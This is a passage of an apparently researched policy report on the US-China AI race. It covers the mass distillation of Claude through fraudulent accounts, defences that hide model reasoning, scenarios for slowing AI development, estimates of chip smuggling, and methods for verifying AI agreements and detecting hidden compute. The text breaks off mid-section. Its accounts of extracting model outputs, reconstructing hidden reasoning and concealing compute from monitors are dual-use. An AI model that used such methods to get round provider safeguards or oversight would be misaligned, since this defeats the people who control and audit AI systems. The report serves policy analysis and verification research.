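Wildeford and Bearman recount in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects software by itself. In September, Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms over five months. Alibaba sent 151 million of these, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. The total was more than ten times the February figure, though some of the increase may reflect better detection.

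Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated classifiers to flag attempts at extraction. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses, so failed attempts cost money. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. It also says the measures might reduce its revenue by 5 to 7%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

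Both companies are reporting on their own defences. Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, and it expects attackers to find ways round its defences. ChinaTalk describes a large Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude, where some sellers also offer their customers' prompts and outputs as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions.

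Hiding a model's reasoning protects its programming skill from being copied less than it protects other skills. When Claude writes software, users can still see the files it edits and the tests it runs, so a Chinese lab can train on those actions. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs have copied the most in programming and have come closest to the frontier there.

Some evidence suggests that the barriers are slowing Chinese developers, though it is hard to tell how much is due to the defences against distillation and how much to a shortage of chips. Since 19 November, an American rule has required many overseas data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports, citing anonymous sources, that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5 partly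 because of the defences. The licensing rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the defences to slow updates of existing models first, while the limits on renting chips affect the pretraining of new ones. Losing a quarter of its compute would set China back by only about 1.3 months on average, according to IFP's conversion. Moonshot expects much longer delays, partly because it depends on rented chips far more than the average Chinese developer does.

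### What if the United States limited compute or automated research?

ChinaTalk's first scenario limits the inputs to American companies' research, for instance by capping compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. The author expects this to shrink the American lead considerably but probably not eliminate it, since each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before. Companies with half the chips would therefore still make much more than half the progress.

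The table uses IFP's figures to illustrate roughly what would happen if American labs gave up part of their compute and Chinese labs kept theirs. In every case, copying is assumed to halve the lead that compute alone would produce.

| American compute given up | Remaining advantage | Lead without copying (months) | Lead with copying (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16-fold | 13 | 6.5 |
| half | 8-fold | 9.8 | 4.9 |
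| three quarters | 4-fold | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| seven eighths | 2-fold | 3.3 | 1.6 |

On these assumptions, American labs would have to give up 15/16 of their compute before Chinese labs caught up. The real margin is probably smaller, because Chinese labs might use their chips more efficiently or be ahead in some skills. Still, a moderate cut in American compute seems unlikely to give Chinese labs the lead.

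A freeze would be more dangerous than a cut, because the ratio of American to Chinese compute would keep falling. How long a limit lasts may therefore matter more than how strict it is. If American compute stayed constant while Chinese compute doubled every year, the 16-fold American advantage would be gone in four years.

A limit on automated research is harder to assess. AI agents run on chips, so the country with more chips can run more agents, and CFR suggests that the American lead may already be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models. If only American companies had to stop, they would give up one of the main uses of their chip advantage, while Chinese labs could go on using agents, starting from programming, their strongest area. American labs would lose little ground as long as automated research adds little to the pace, but they could lose their whole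 lead if a Chinese lab reached a self-sustaining acceleration that American labs were barred from starting.

### What if American labs held finished models for longer?

In the second scenario, American labs keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. The author supposes that following American developers is worth about six months to Chinese labs. If American labs hold back each model for an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance may hardly change.

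The last section's example of copying shows why. A leader moved at 0.8 of its full speed, and its rival moved at 0.5 unaided plus 0.1 for every month it was behind, which kept the gap at three months. Now suppose the leader starts holding back every new model for six months, and the rival can learn only from released ones. The rival then has nothing new to copy for the first six months. It catches up with the leader's last public model after about five months and briefly tops the public rankings. But by then the leader's internal model is almost four months ahead of the rival's, and that lead settles at nearly eight months if the policy continues.

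Public rankings could therefore make it look as if the leader had lost the race by testing for longer, just as its real lead was growing. That could create political pressure to release early, particularly if the leader couldn't prove to outsiders how good its internal model was.

How much holding models back slows Chinese labs depends on how much of their copying requires a released model. Distillation requires one, but theft and conversations between researchers don't, and keeping a model inside a company for longer gives spies more time to steal it before its release. A cheap dataset may also come onto the market at the same time whether or not the leader has released its model.

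Holding a model back longer allows more testing before customers, criminals and rivals get it, but it doesn't slow internal research. The two scenarios therefore address different dangers, and ChinaTalk notes that they can be combined.

### What could still let China take the lead?

Chinese chips are the main long-term threat to the American lead. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with the chip designer Huawei. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

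Huawei will produce only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026, according to an IFP forecast cited by Hudson Institute. Fast memory is another bottleneck. The Chinese company CXMT has begun to make a type that South Korean firms were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. AI Futures Project expects American developers to win a race decided in the late 2020s, but concedes that China would be in a strong position if the decisive acceleration came in the 2030s. A slowdown of several months gives Chinese factories little time to catch up, but several years might be enough.

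More efficient methods could help Chinese developers sooner. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), match models three or four times its size. DeepSeek has also led the field in making models cheaper to run. ChinaTalk doubts that efficiency can overcome the chip shortage, because American labs can run more experiments and can adopt any method that Chinese labs publish. But a cap on American compute would reduce the number of experiments American labs could run, and Chinese labs could stop publishing.

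The barriers to copying might make Chinese labs more original. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly argued that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap with American developers but would make it hard to surpass them. If other Chinese labs do the same, they may fall further behind at first and then advance faster on their own.

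The Chinese government could also combine the country's chips and researchers in a single project, which would end some duplicated work. But according to Hindustan Times, each of America's largest technology companies owns more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined. A national project would still have less compute than one of these companies, unless that company had given up much of its own.

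Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that few of China's other supposed advantages matter over the length of a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power is of little use for AI without chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the web, and labs in both countries pretrain on largely the same text. But looking further ahead, Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, thinks a Chinese company could lead the world within three to five years, according to Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China’s growing technological ambitions*.

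The evidence favours ChinaTalk's conclusion for a slowdown of a few months to perhaps a year. The evidence for it is weaker if the slowdown lasts several years, or if it means giving up automated research just as that research begins to speed up progress. Qian's interviews in Washington suggest that even a secure lead might not reassure American policymakers, because nobody could tell her how large a lead would be enough.

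### How have people in China responded, and how careful are its developers?

Chinese state media were suspicious of the September calls for a slower pace. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays interviews from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said AI companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway risks a cover for commercial interests.

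Ma and Li are commentators, so their remarks are poor evidence of what Beijing would accept in a negotiation. But their suspicion has some basis, since Amodei's essay called for tighter chip controls on China as well as pacing. Xiao makes the point more moderately in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, arguing that American talk of safety has become increasingly fused with national security. China has little reason to join an American slowdown designed to preserve a lead.

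Beijing might still slow Chinese developers for its own reasons. In 2026, concern about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos led the White House to introduce what amounted to an approval system for the strongest models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers whether the Chinese government would license, lock down or leave alone a similar model from a Chinese lab. A government that worries about losing control of information has reason to fear such a model, even if it doesn't share American ideas about superintelligence.

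It is harder to establish how carefully Chinese labs test their models. Anthropic accuses them of releasing near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse, but Anthropic is a competitor and was defending its own restrictions. Quick release is weak evidence of carelessness, because a lab that must release new models to raise money has a strong reason to hurry, whatever it thinks about safety. Since 2023, China has required companies to assess many public AI services before launch. Those assessments mostly cover prohibited content, so they don't show how well a lab checks for dangerous skills in hacking or biology.

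Publishing a model's weights creates a separate problem, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer can't withdraw it. A Chinese lab that publishes its weights could test as thoroughly as Anthropic and still have less control over what happens after release.

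## How much AI computing power could be kept out of sight?

Estimates of China's position depend partly on counts of its chips, and those counts can miss hidden chips. Researchers call AI chips "undeclared compute" if those meant to monitor them don't know where they are or what they are being used for. Under an agreement to slow AI development, each side would want to know how large a project the other could run in secret. No such agreement exists yet, so most of the evidence comes from American export controls, which have given Chinese buyers a reason to hide chips since 2022.

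### What do the public trackers show?

According to Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and about 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, the total sold would reach roughly 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026.

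Chip companies don't consistently publish their sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* infers them for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from revenue, prices and analysts' estimates. In most of its 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. An error of 5% in the world total would be a million H100e, so these figures are too rough to reveal a hidden stock of a few hundred thousand.

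Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025. But its *AI Chip Owners* tracker leaves out smuggled chips and puts a "significant minority" of the world's compute under "Other". It also assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so it doesn't show who is using them. A separate tracker, *AI Chip Users*, covers only five American developers.

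Locating the chips is harder still. When Epoch launched its map of large data centres in November 2025, the map covered 13 American sites with the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s, roughly 15% of the chips delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. TechSpot reported the 15% as the hidden share, which seems to reverse the figure. By September 2026 the map covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

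More than half of the world's AI compute is therefore missing from this map, but most of the missing compute probably isn't hidden. Epoch AI tripled its coverage in ten months by looking at more sites, while the world stock was growing quickly. Many of the remaining chips are probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has mapped yet. However, Epoch AI finds sites mainly through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, which are much less useful for finding sites whose owners want to hide them.

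Epoch estimates from customs records that roughly 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese companies rent about a million of those in other countries. A covert project could hardly rely on chips hosted by a foreign company, so on ChinaTalk's central estimate it could use at most 1.8 million H100e.

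The United States has far more computing power that it could hide. One percent of its share of the 2025 stock would be about 144,000 H100e, more than the largest known data centre held in late 2024.

### How many chips have smugglers hidden?

Smuggling into China is the best measured case of hidden compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's, and roughly what Elon Musk's xAI had at the time.

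Epoch combined two estimates. One starts outside China and uses court cases and news reports to count chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two cases make up nearly 90% of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that was sending it on to China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

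Epoch discounted the total reported smuggling for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up to account for smuggling that nobody had noticed. It assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and so multiplied the discounted total by about four. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The detection rate matters more to this estimate than any other assumption. Epoch considers rates from 10% to 80% plausible, which would make the true amount anywhere from ten times to 1.25 times what investigators found.

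The other estimate starts with the market inside China. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of banned chips in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Epoch multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's annual sales, about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added an amount for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100e.

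The closeness of the two medians is only partly reassuring, because the same shipments can appear in both sets of evidence. Epoch acknowledges that averaging the two estimates also narrowed the range. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than the lower limit of either estimate alone (180,000 and 230,000), so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the headline range.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e is lower, mainly because it assumes that smugglers brought in fewer of Nvidia's newest chips. The estimate also depends heavily on a few discoveries. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

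Governments can also badly underestimate how many chips a country has. In July 2025, Bloomberg found plans for Chinese data centres with about 115,000 banned Nvidia chips. American officials then thought that only about 25,000 such chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). People who knew the black market doubted that any network could smuggle over 100,000. Epoch now estimates that 169,000 arrived in 2024 alone, and the bottom of its range is 66,000. The officials may have counted only the chips they could confirm, and a treaty inspector would be tempted to do the same.

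These chips are hidden from the US government, but selling them is legal in China, so their owners can run them openly there. The smuggling figures are therefore good evidence of how many chips can be diverted from the supply chain. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could gather half a million chips in one project and run them in secret, particularly since many of the buyers ordered only a few hundred at a time.

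### What gave away the chips in Shanghai?

In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in a Shanghai data centre. The equipment included a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 processors that can weigh more than 1,500 kg. Nvidia's chief executive had once said such systems were too big to smuggle.

Bloomberg's reporters found the rack in loan documents, according to their report, which The Straits Times carried as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. One of the companies had offered the rack as collateral for 96 million yuan, and a filing to Chinese regulators gave its serial number. The reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it. Alice Huang founded Megaspeed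 and has ties to investors in the data centre, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the hardware there.

An earlier shipment to the other company, flown from Malaysia in May 2025, also left evidence. A customs document described the goods as storage chassis, but the product code was for computing servers, and the unit price of $264,108 was far too high for a storage chassis.

The filings cover only a small amount of hardware, so they confirm a smuggling route but don't help much in estimating its volume. Local media say the site could eventually house 800,000 servers. Bloomberg calculated that Chinese chips would struggle to deliver the planned computing power with the planned electricity, which suggests the operators expected to get more foreign chips.

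Reporters have used paperwork like this for years. For *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers*, Baptista, Potkin and Cherney went through hundreds of Chinese tender documents for Reuters and found ten institutions that had obtained restricted chips through resellers. All these buyers left records because they were doing ordinary business with banks, customs officers and suppliers. A government project could pay from a secret budget and keep its tenders off the internet, so it would leave far fewer records.

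### How would monitors find a hidden project?

Accounting for chips from the factory onward looks like the most promising method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips, so production is much easier to watch than thousands of buildings. Monitors would record each chip as it left the factory and later check that it was still where its owner said it was.

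A future chip could help by reporting its own location. It would exchange signed messages with servers in known places, which would time its replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its messages, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place. Nvidia is reportedly developing a location feature for its Blackwell chips.

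Good accounting would catch a company that diverted new chips after the count began. It would be much less effective at tracking the tens of millions of H100e already sold, because monitors would have to reconstruct where they went from sales records and owners' declarations. Accounting also requires access to every important factory. American officials could order Nvidia to hand over its serial numbers, but they would need China's consent to count the chips Huawei designs.

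Satellite images work well for finding large, purpose-built sites. Epoch's analysts count and measure a building's cooling fans to estimate how much heat it must remove and how much power it draws. TechSpot reports that the result can be off by up to a factor of two, depending on fan speed. Even so, Epoch could estimate from outside that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

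The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images alongside other methods. The images show buildings and equipment but not what the computers inside are doing. An owner could put AI chips into an existing data centre, where an analyst would see little change, or into a factory that already has cooling equipment. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which a thermal satellite may be able to detect, but steelworks and chemical plants are hot as well.

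**Inspections** would let monitors count chips at declared sites and install cameras to make sure none left. A single visit isn't enough, because chips can be moved afterwards. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describes an alleged scheme that began with legal shipments of chips to data centres in South-East Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. Dealers then reportedly took the servers apart and moved them to China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of such phantom data centres.

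The Megaspeed case shows that comparing inspections with other records can expose discrepancies. Import figures and Nvidia's own count differed by 50,000 chips, which is enough to start an investigation but doesn't show where the chips went. Inspectors also can't visit a site that nobody has declared or detected, and a government may refuse to admit them to data centres that run its classified networks.

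Informants can reveal a project whatever its physical form. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It treats satellite images only as a supplement. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and could start quickly, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

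A secret project is harder to hide when more people know about it. For a rough calculation, suppose each person who knows has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the project in any year, independently of the others. A project known to 1,000 people then has about a 37% chance of staying secret for one year and a 5% chance of staying secret for three. With 100 people, the three-year chance is 74%. If AI did more of the research, fewer people would need to know, which could make the project less likely to be exposed by an informant.

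### How much electricity would a hidden project need?

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need 120 MW. A study of underwater data centres, discussed below, uses 150 MW for the same number of chips. At 130 MW per 100,000 chips, which is between the two figures, a project with 500,000 H100s would need about 650 MW.

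A new site of that size would be hard to hide on a public grid. In November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) expected several of the largest American data centres to need 1,000 MW soon, and analysts had found those sites easily. The project's computing power would also be large, though no longer exceptional. The largest single site held 300,000 H100e in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. That record has doubled every seven months, which would put it at about 1.6 million by November 2026.

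But chips need less electricity for the same work each year. Scher and Thiergart cite a gain of about 1.6-fold a year in performance per watt. After four years, the same 500,000 H100e would need

650 / 1.6⁴ ≈ 100 MW.

About 500 data centres had more than 10 MW each in 2023, so a 100 MW site would be big but far from unique. A government could also power it without the public grid. The reactors in American naval ships produce from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

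Power use could become a better or a worse clue, depending on the project's goal. The table compares a project that keeps 500,000 H100e, one that aims only to reach a fixed level of capability, and one that aims to keep the same share of the world's compute. It assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year (Scher and Thiergart's figure) and that the world's stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

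| Years from the start | Same 500,000 H100e (MW) | Same capability (MW) | Same share of world compute (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 650 | 650 | 650 |
| 1 | 410 | 140 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 250 | 28 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 160 | 6 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 100 | 1 | 3,900 |

These are simple extrapolations, and nobody knows whether the trends will last that long. If they do, a project that tries to keep up with an unrestricted frontier will soon need as much electricity as a large city, while one that tries to repeat what the best developers did three years earlier will need no more than a small data centre. An agreement that stopped the frontier from advancing would therefore make power use a weaker clue to hidden projects, because a rival would need less and less electricity to overtake the leader.

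The power savings also depend on new chips. A project that relies on stockpiled H100s needs 650 MW for as long as it runs them. To save power by replacing them, it has to get hundreds of thousands of H100e in newer chips past monitors who count chips at the factory. Monitoring both power use and chip production can make each option harder.

The project would be easier to hide if it were split across many sites, provided that those sites could train one model together. A hundred sites with 5,000 H100s each would draw about 6 MW apiece, which Scher and Thiergart think is probably too little to reveal them. Even a single large site might pass as something else, since heavy power use alone doesn't show that a building contains AI chips. An aluminium smelter can also use several hundred megawatts around the clock.

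### Could a data centre hide under the sea?

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examines whether a state could run 100,000 H100e on the seabed, a fifth of the computing power of the project in the example above. Companies have already put small data centres there, in sealed capsules cooled by seawater. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. The Chinese company Highlander operates capsules off Hainan that hold about 400 servers each.

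Electricity and cooling are manageable. Undersea cables already carry far more than the 150 to 200 MW such a project would need, and cold water is plentiful. At 2 MW per capsule, which is more than anyone has verifiably run underwater, the project would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

Repairs are the main obstacle to training a large model underwater. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. On land, many of these faults need a technician to reseat a connector or clean the end of a fibre. Underwater, the operator would have to raise the capsule or install many spare parts and connections in advance. Microsoft's underwater servers failed only an eighth as often as similar ones on land,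 probably because the capsule contained dry nitrogen and no people. But according to the study, cleaner air doesn't prevent faults in optical connections, which are among the worst problems in large training runs.

Once in operation, an underwater site might be hard to detect. The warming at the surface depends on how much water carries the heat away:

warming = heat output / (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of the site × depth of mixing).

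A current of 0.17 metres per second keeps the warming below 0.3 °C at a site that is 100 metres wide and releases 200 MW of heat into a layer of water 10 metres thick. Coastal currents are usually faster than that, and sea temperature naturally varies by at least 0.3 °C. A calm lake would be a poor hiding place, since 150 MW could warm its surface by 0.7 to 2.4 °C.

Underwater microphones would do slightly better. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 Hz, and a floating sensor could probably pick up the sound within 5 to 20 km. Most of that range lies inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so monitors would still have to send an underwater vehicle with sonar to identify the source.

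Construction would be much easier to notice. Of the world's 60 or so cable-laying ships, perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the necessary power cable, and satellites can follow them even if they switch off their transponders. Relatively few shipyards can build the pressure-resistant hulls. But a state that laid its cables before monitoring began, or passed them off as a link to an offshore wind farm, could avoid suspicion during construction.

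Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is an unlikely hiding place because there are easier ones on land. A mine gives technicians normal access to the machines, and the operator can disguise the excavation as mining. An ordinary industrial building is easier still, since lorries can deliver the servers without attracting attention. They acknowledge that the heat and sound calculations are only rough, but the argument about repairs doesn't depend on them.

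### How long did earlier secret programmes last?

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the weapons programme that the treaty banned. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues could investigate in the city only after the Soviet Union collapsed. They showed in 1994 that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

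Western governments learned the scale of the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. That was 17 years after the treaty was signed. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme for about ten years. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly began to develop ways of enriching uranium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre to check the nuclear fuel that Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings at the centre. The inspectors had no right to search those buildings. The scientists' main method used huge electromagnets. The United States had abandoned this method after the Second World War, and few foreign analysts were looking for it.

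After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was forced to accept much more intrusive inspections. A defector described the magnets, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying some of them away. Without the war, the programme might have stayed hidden for longer.

In both cases, people with inside knowledge revealed what years of outside observation had not. But the Soviet case also shows how rare such disclosures can be. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, put its staff at about 30,000. If that many people worked there for 15 years and only one senior defector exposed it, the rate was about one in 450,000 per person per year, far below the one in a thousand assumed earlier. Many staff knew only their own part of the work, and Soviet citizens could hardly travel abroad. AI researchers in most countries move about more freely and have colleagues elsewhere, so the rate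 for an AI project probably lies somewhere in the very wide range between the two figures.

A covert AI project would be harder to supply. Biologists can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small sample, and Iraq could build its magnets largely from ordinary industrial equipment. Nobody can make advanced AI chips in either of these ways. A project that uses hundreds of thousands of chips has to get them from a supply chain that other countries can watch, and keep getting more to stay near the frontier.

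In other respects, the AI project would be easier to hide. An anthrax leak leaves victims, and uranium enrichment leaves particles that a laboratory can identify from a swab. Training a model leaves no comparable evidence outside the building. The same chips can also do both permitted and forbidden work, so a government might not need a secret site. It could run the forbidden training in a declared data centre and lie about what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking how known data centres use their chips as a separate task from finding hidden data centres.

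AI differs from these earlier cases most in how quickly monitors would need to find a covert project. The Soviet programme stayed hidden for 17 years and the Iraqi one for ten, while leads in AI are a matter of months. Monitors who found a covert AI project after two years would have been much faster than in either case, but they might still be too late.

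## Could new hardware or scattered training escape monitoring?

Monitors can find AI projects by counting chips and looking for power-hungry buildings only while AI development needs both. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the usual reasons for monitoring compute: developers need it, it takes up physical space, governments can measure or withhold it, and few companies control it. Monitoring therefore assumes that only a few factories can make AI chips and that inspectors can recognise one. It also assumes that training needs thousands of these chips on one large site, drawing a lot of power and exchanging data over very fast links.

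### What if the chips come from an unmonitored factory?

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Even with production this concentrated, counting chips doesn't always show who gets them. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo after a chip matching one it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor.

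China's own chip production is a bigger gap in monitoring. Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and the Shanghai company SMIC manufactures them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists specifications that put the Ascend 910C at about 0.6 of an Nvidia H100 and the older 910B at about a third. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. One of its systems links 384 Ascend 910C chips to reach 230 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), while an Nvidia system reaches 162 petaflops with 72 chips.

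In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, or roughly 360,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). If world sales kept growing at their recent rate, they would total about 30 million H100e that year, and Huawei's output would be little more than 1% of that. At Huawei's planned rate, a covert project would need all of the company's 910C output for well over a year to get 500,000 H100e, or almost 14 years if it could divert only a tenth of the chips.

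Outsiders can easily misjudge this output. They can estimate it by multiplying the number of silicon wafers a factory processes by the number of chips on each wafer and the share of chips that work. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that nearly 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year before. An analyst who still used the old share would have missed about half the production.

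Forecasts of Chinese chipmaking also vary widely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites one expert who thinks China is years or decades from self-sufficiency and another who sees its chips approaching recent Western designs. It also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry. In 2026, Chinese factories made too few chips to supply a large covert project without anyone noticing the shortage elsewhere, but output might not stay that low throughout a ten-year agreement.

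### Which chips do the rules leave out?

Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to classify certain chips as AI chips and ignore the rest, as American export controls do. Some of the ignored chips can still do AI work.

Gaming processors are the most common example. The United States barred exports of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card to China in 2023 because it is also useful for AI. The card does about a sixth of an H100's work and draws up to 450 watts, so matching one H100 takes six cards and 2,700 watts instead of 700. A project with 500,000 H100e would need three million cards, which would draw 1,350 MW before cooling, compared with 350 MW for the H100s. Its owner would avoid a count of AI chips but would have much more electricity use to hide. Gaming cards already work for training on a small scale. In June 2026, the start-up Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion parameters on thousands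 of mixed processors, some of them in gaming machines, according to Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026).

Inference-only chips, such as those from the American company Groq, run finished models but are poorly suited to training them. Scher and Thiergart think such chips might help with monitoring, since a country could use them to serve customers without being able to train models. But much of the work in reinforcement learning is running the model to produce attempts. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that when the start-up Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way, producing attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. A rule that exempted inference-only chips would leave out hardware that could do much of this training and later run AI agents as researchers.

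Counting chips would understate the computing power of wafer-scale systems. The American company Cerebras makes a single processor from a whole silicon wafer, and it does the work of many ordinary chips but would count as one. A rule that measures total computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e) would avoid this problem. Monitors at TSMC, which makes the wafers, would also detect these processors.

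### Could a different kind of computer hide the power use?

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. Ordinary chips use a lot of energy moving those weights between memory and processor. Several unconventional designs avoid some of that movement, so a training site built from them might need far less electricity.

**Photonic chips** compute with light. They encode the inputs in beams, then split and recombine the beams so that they interfere. The splitter settings act as the weights, and detectors measure the resulting sums. The multiplication itself takes almost no energy, but converting signals between electricity and light does take energy.

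In 2025, the American company Lightmatter described in *Nature* a photonic processor that performed 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts. That is about 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt, while an H100 is rated at about 1.4 trillion. The comparison is rough because the number formats differ, but it shows no energy saving. Lightmatter's processor ran models that other computers had trained. The most ambitious published attempt to train a model with light was in 2024, when a group that included the French company LightOn trained a language model with just over a billion parameters. Light did only one step of the calculation, and ordinary chips did the rest.

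**Analogue in-memory chips** do the arithmetic inside the memory, so the weights don't have to move. Each memory cell stores a weight as its conductance, meaning how easily it lets current through. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, and the current through each cell is the voltage times the conductance. Cells on the same wire add their currents together:

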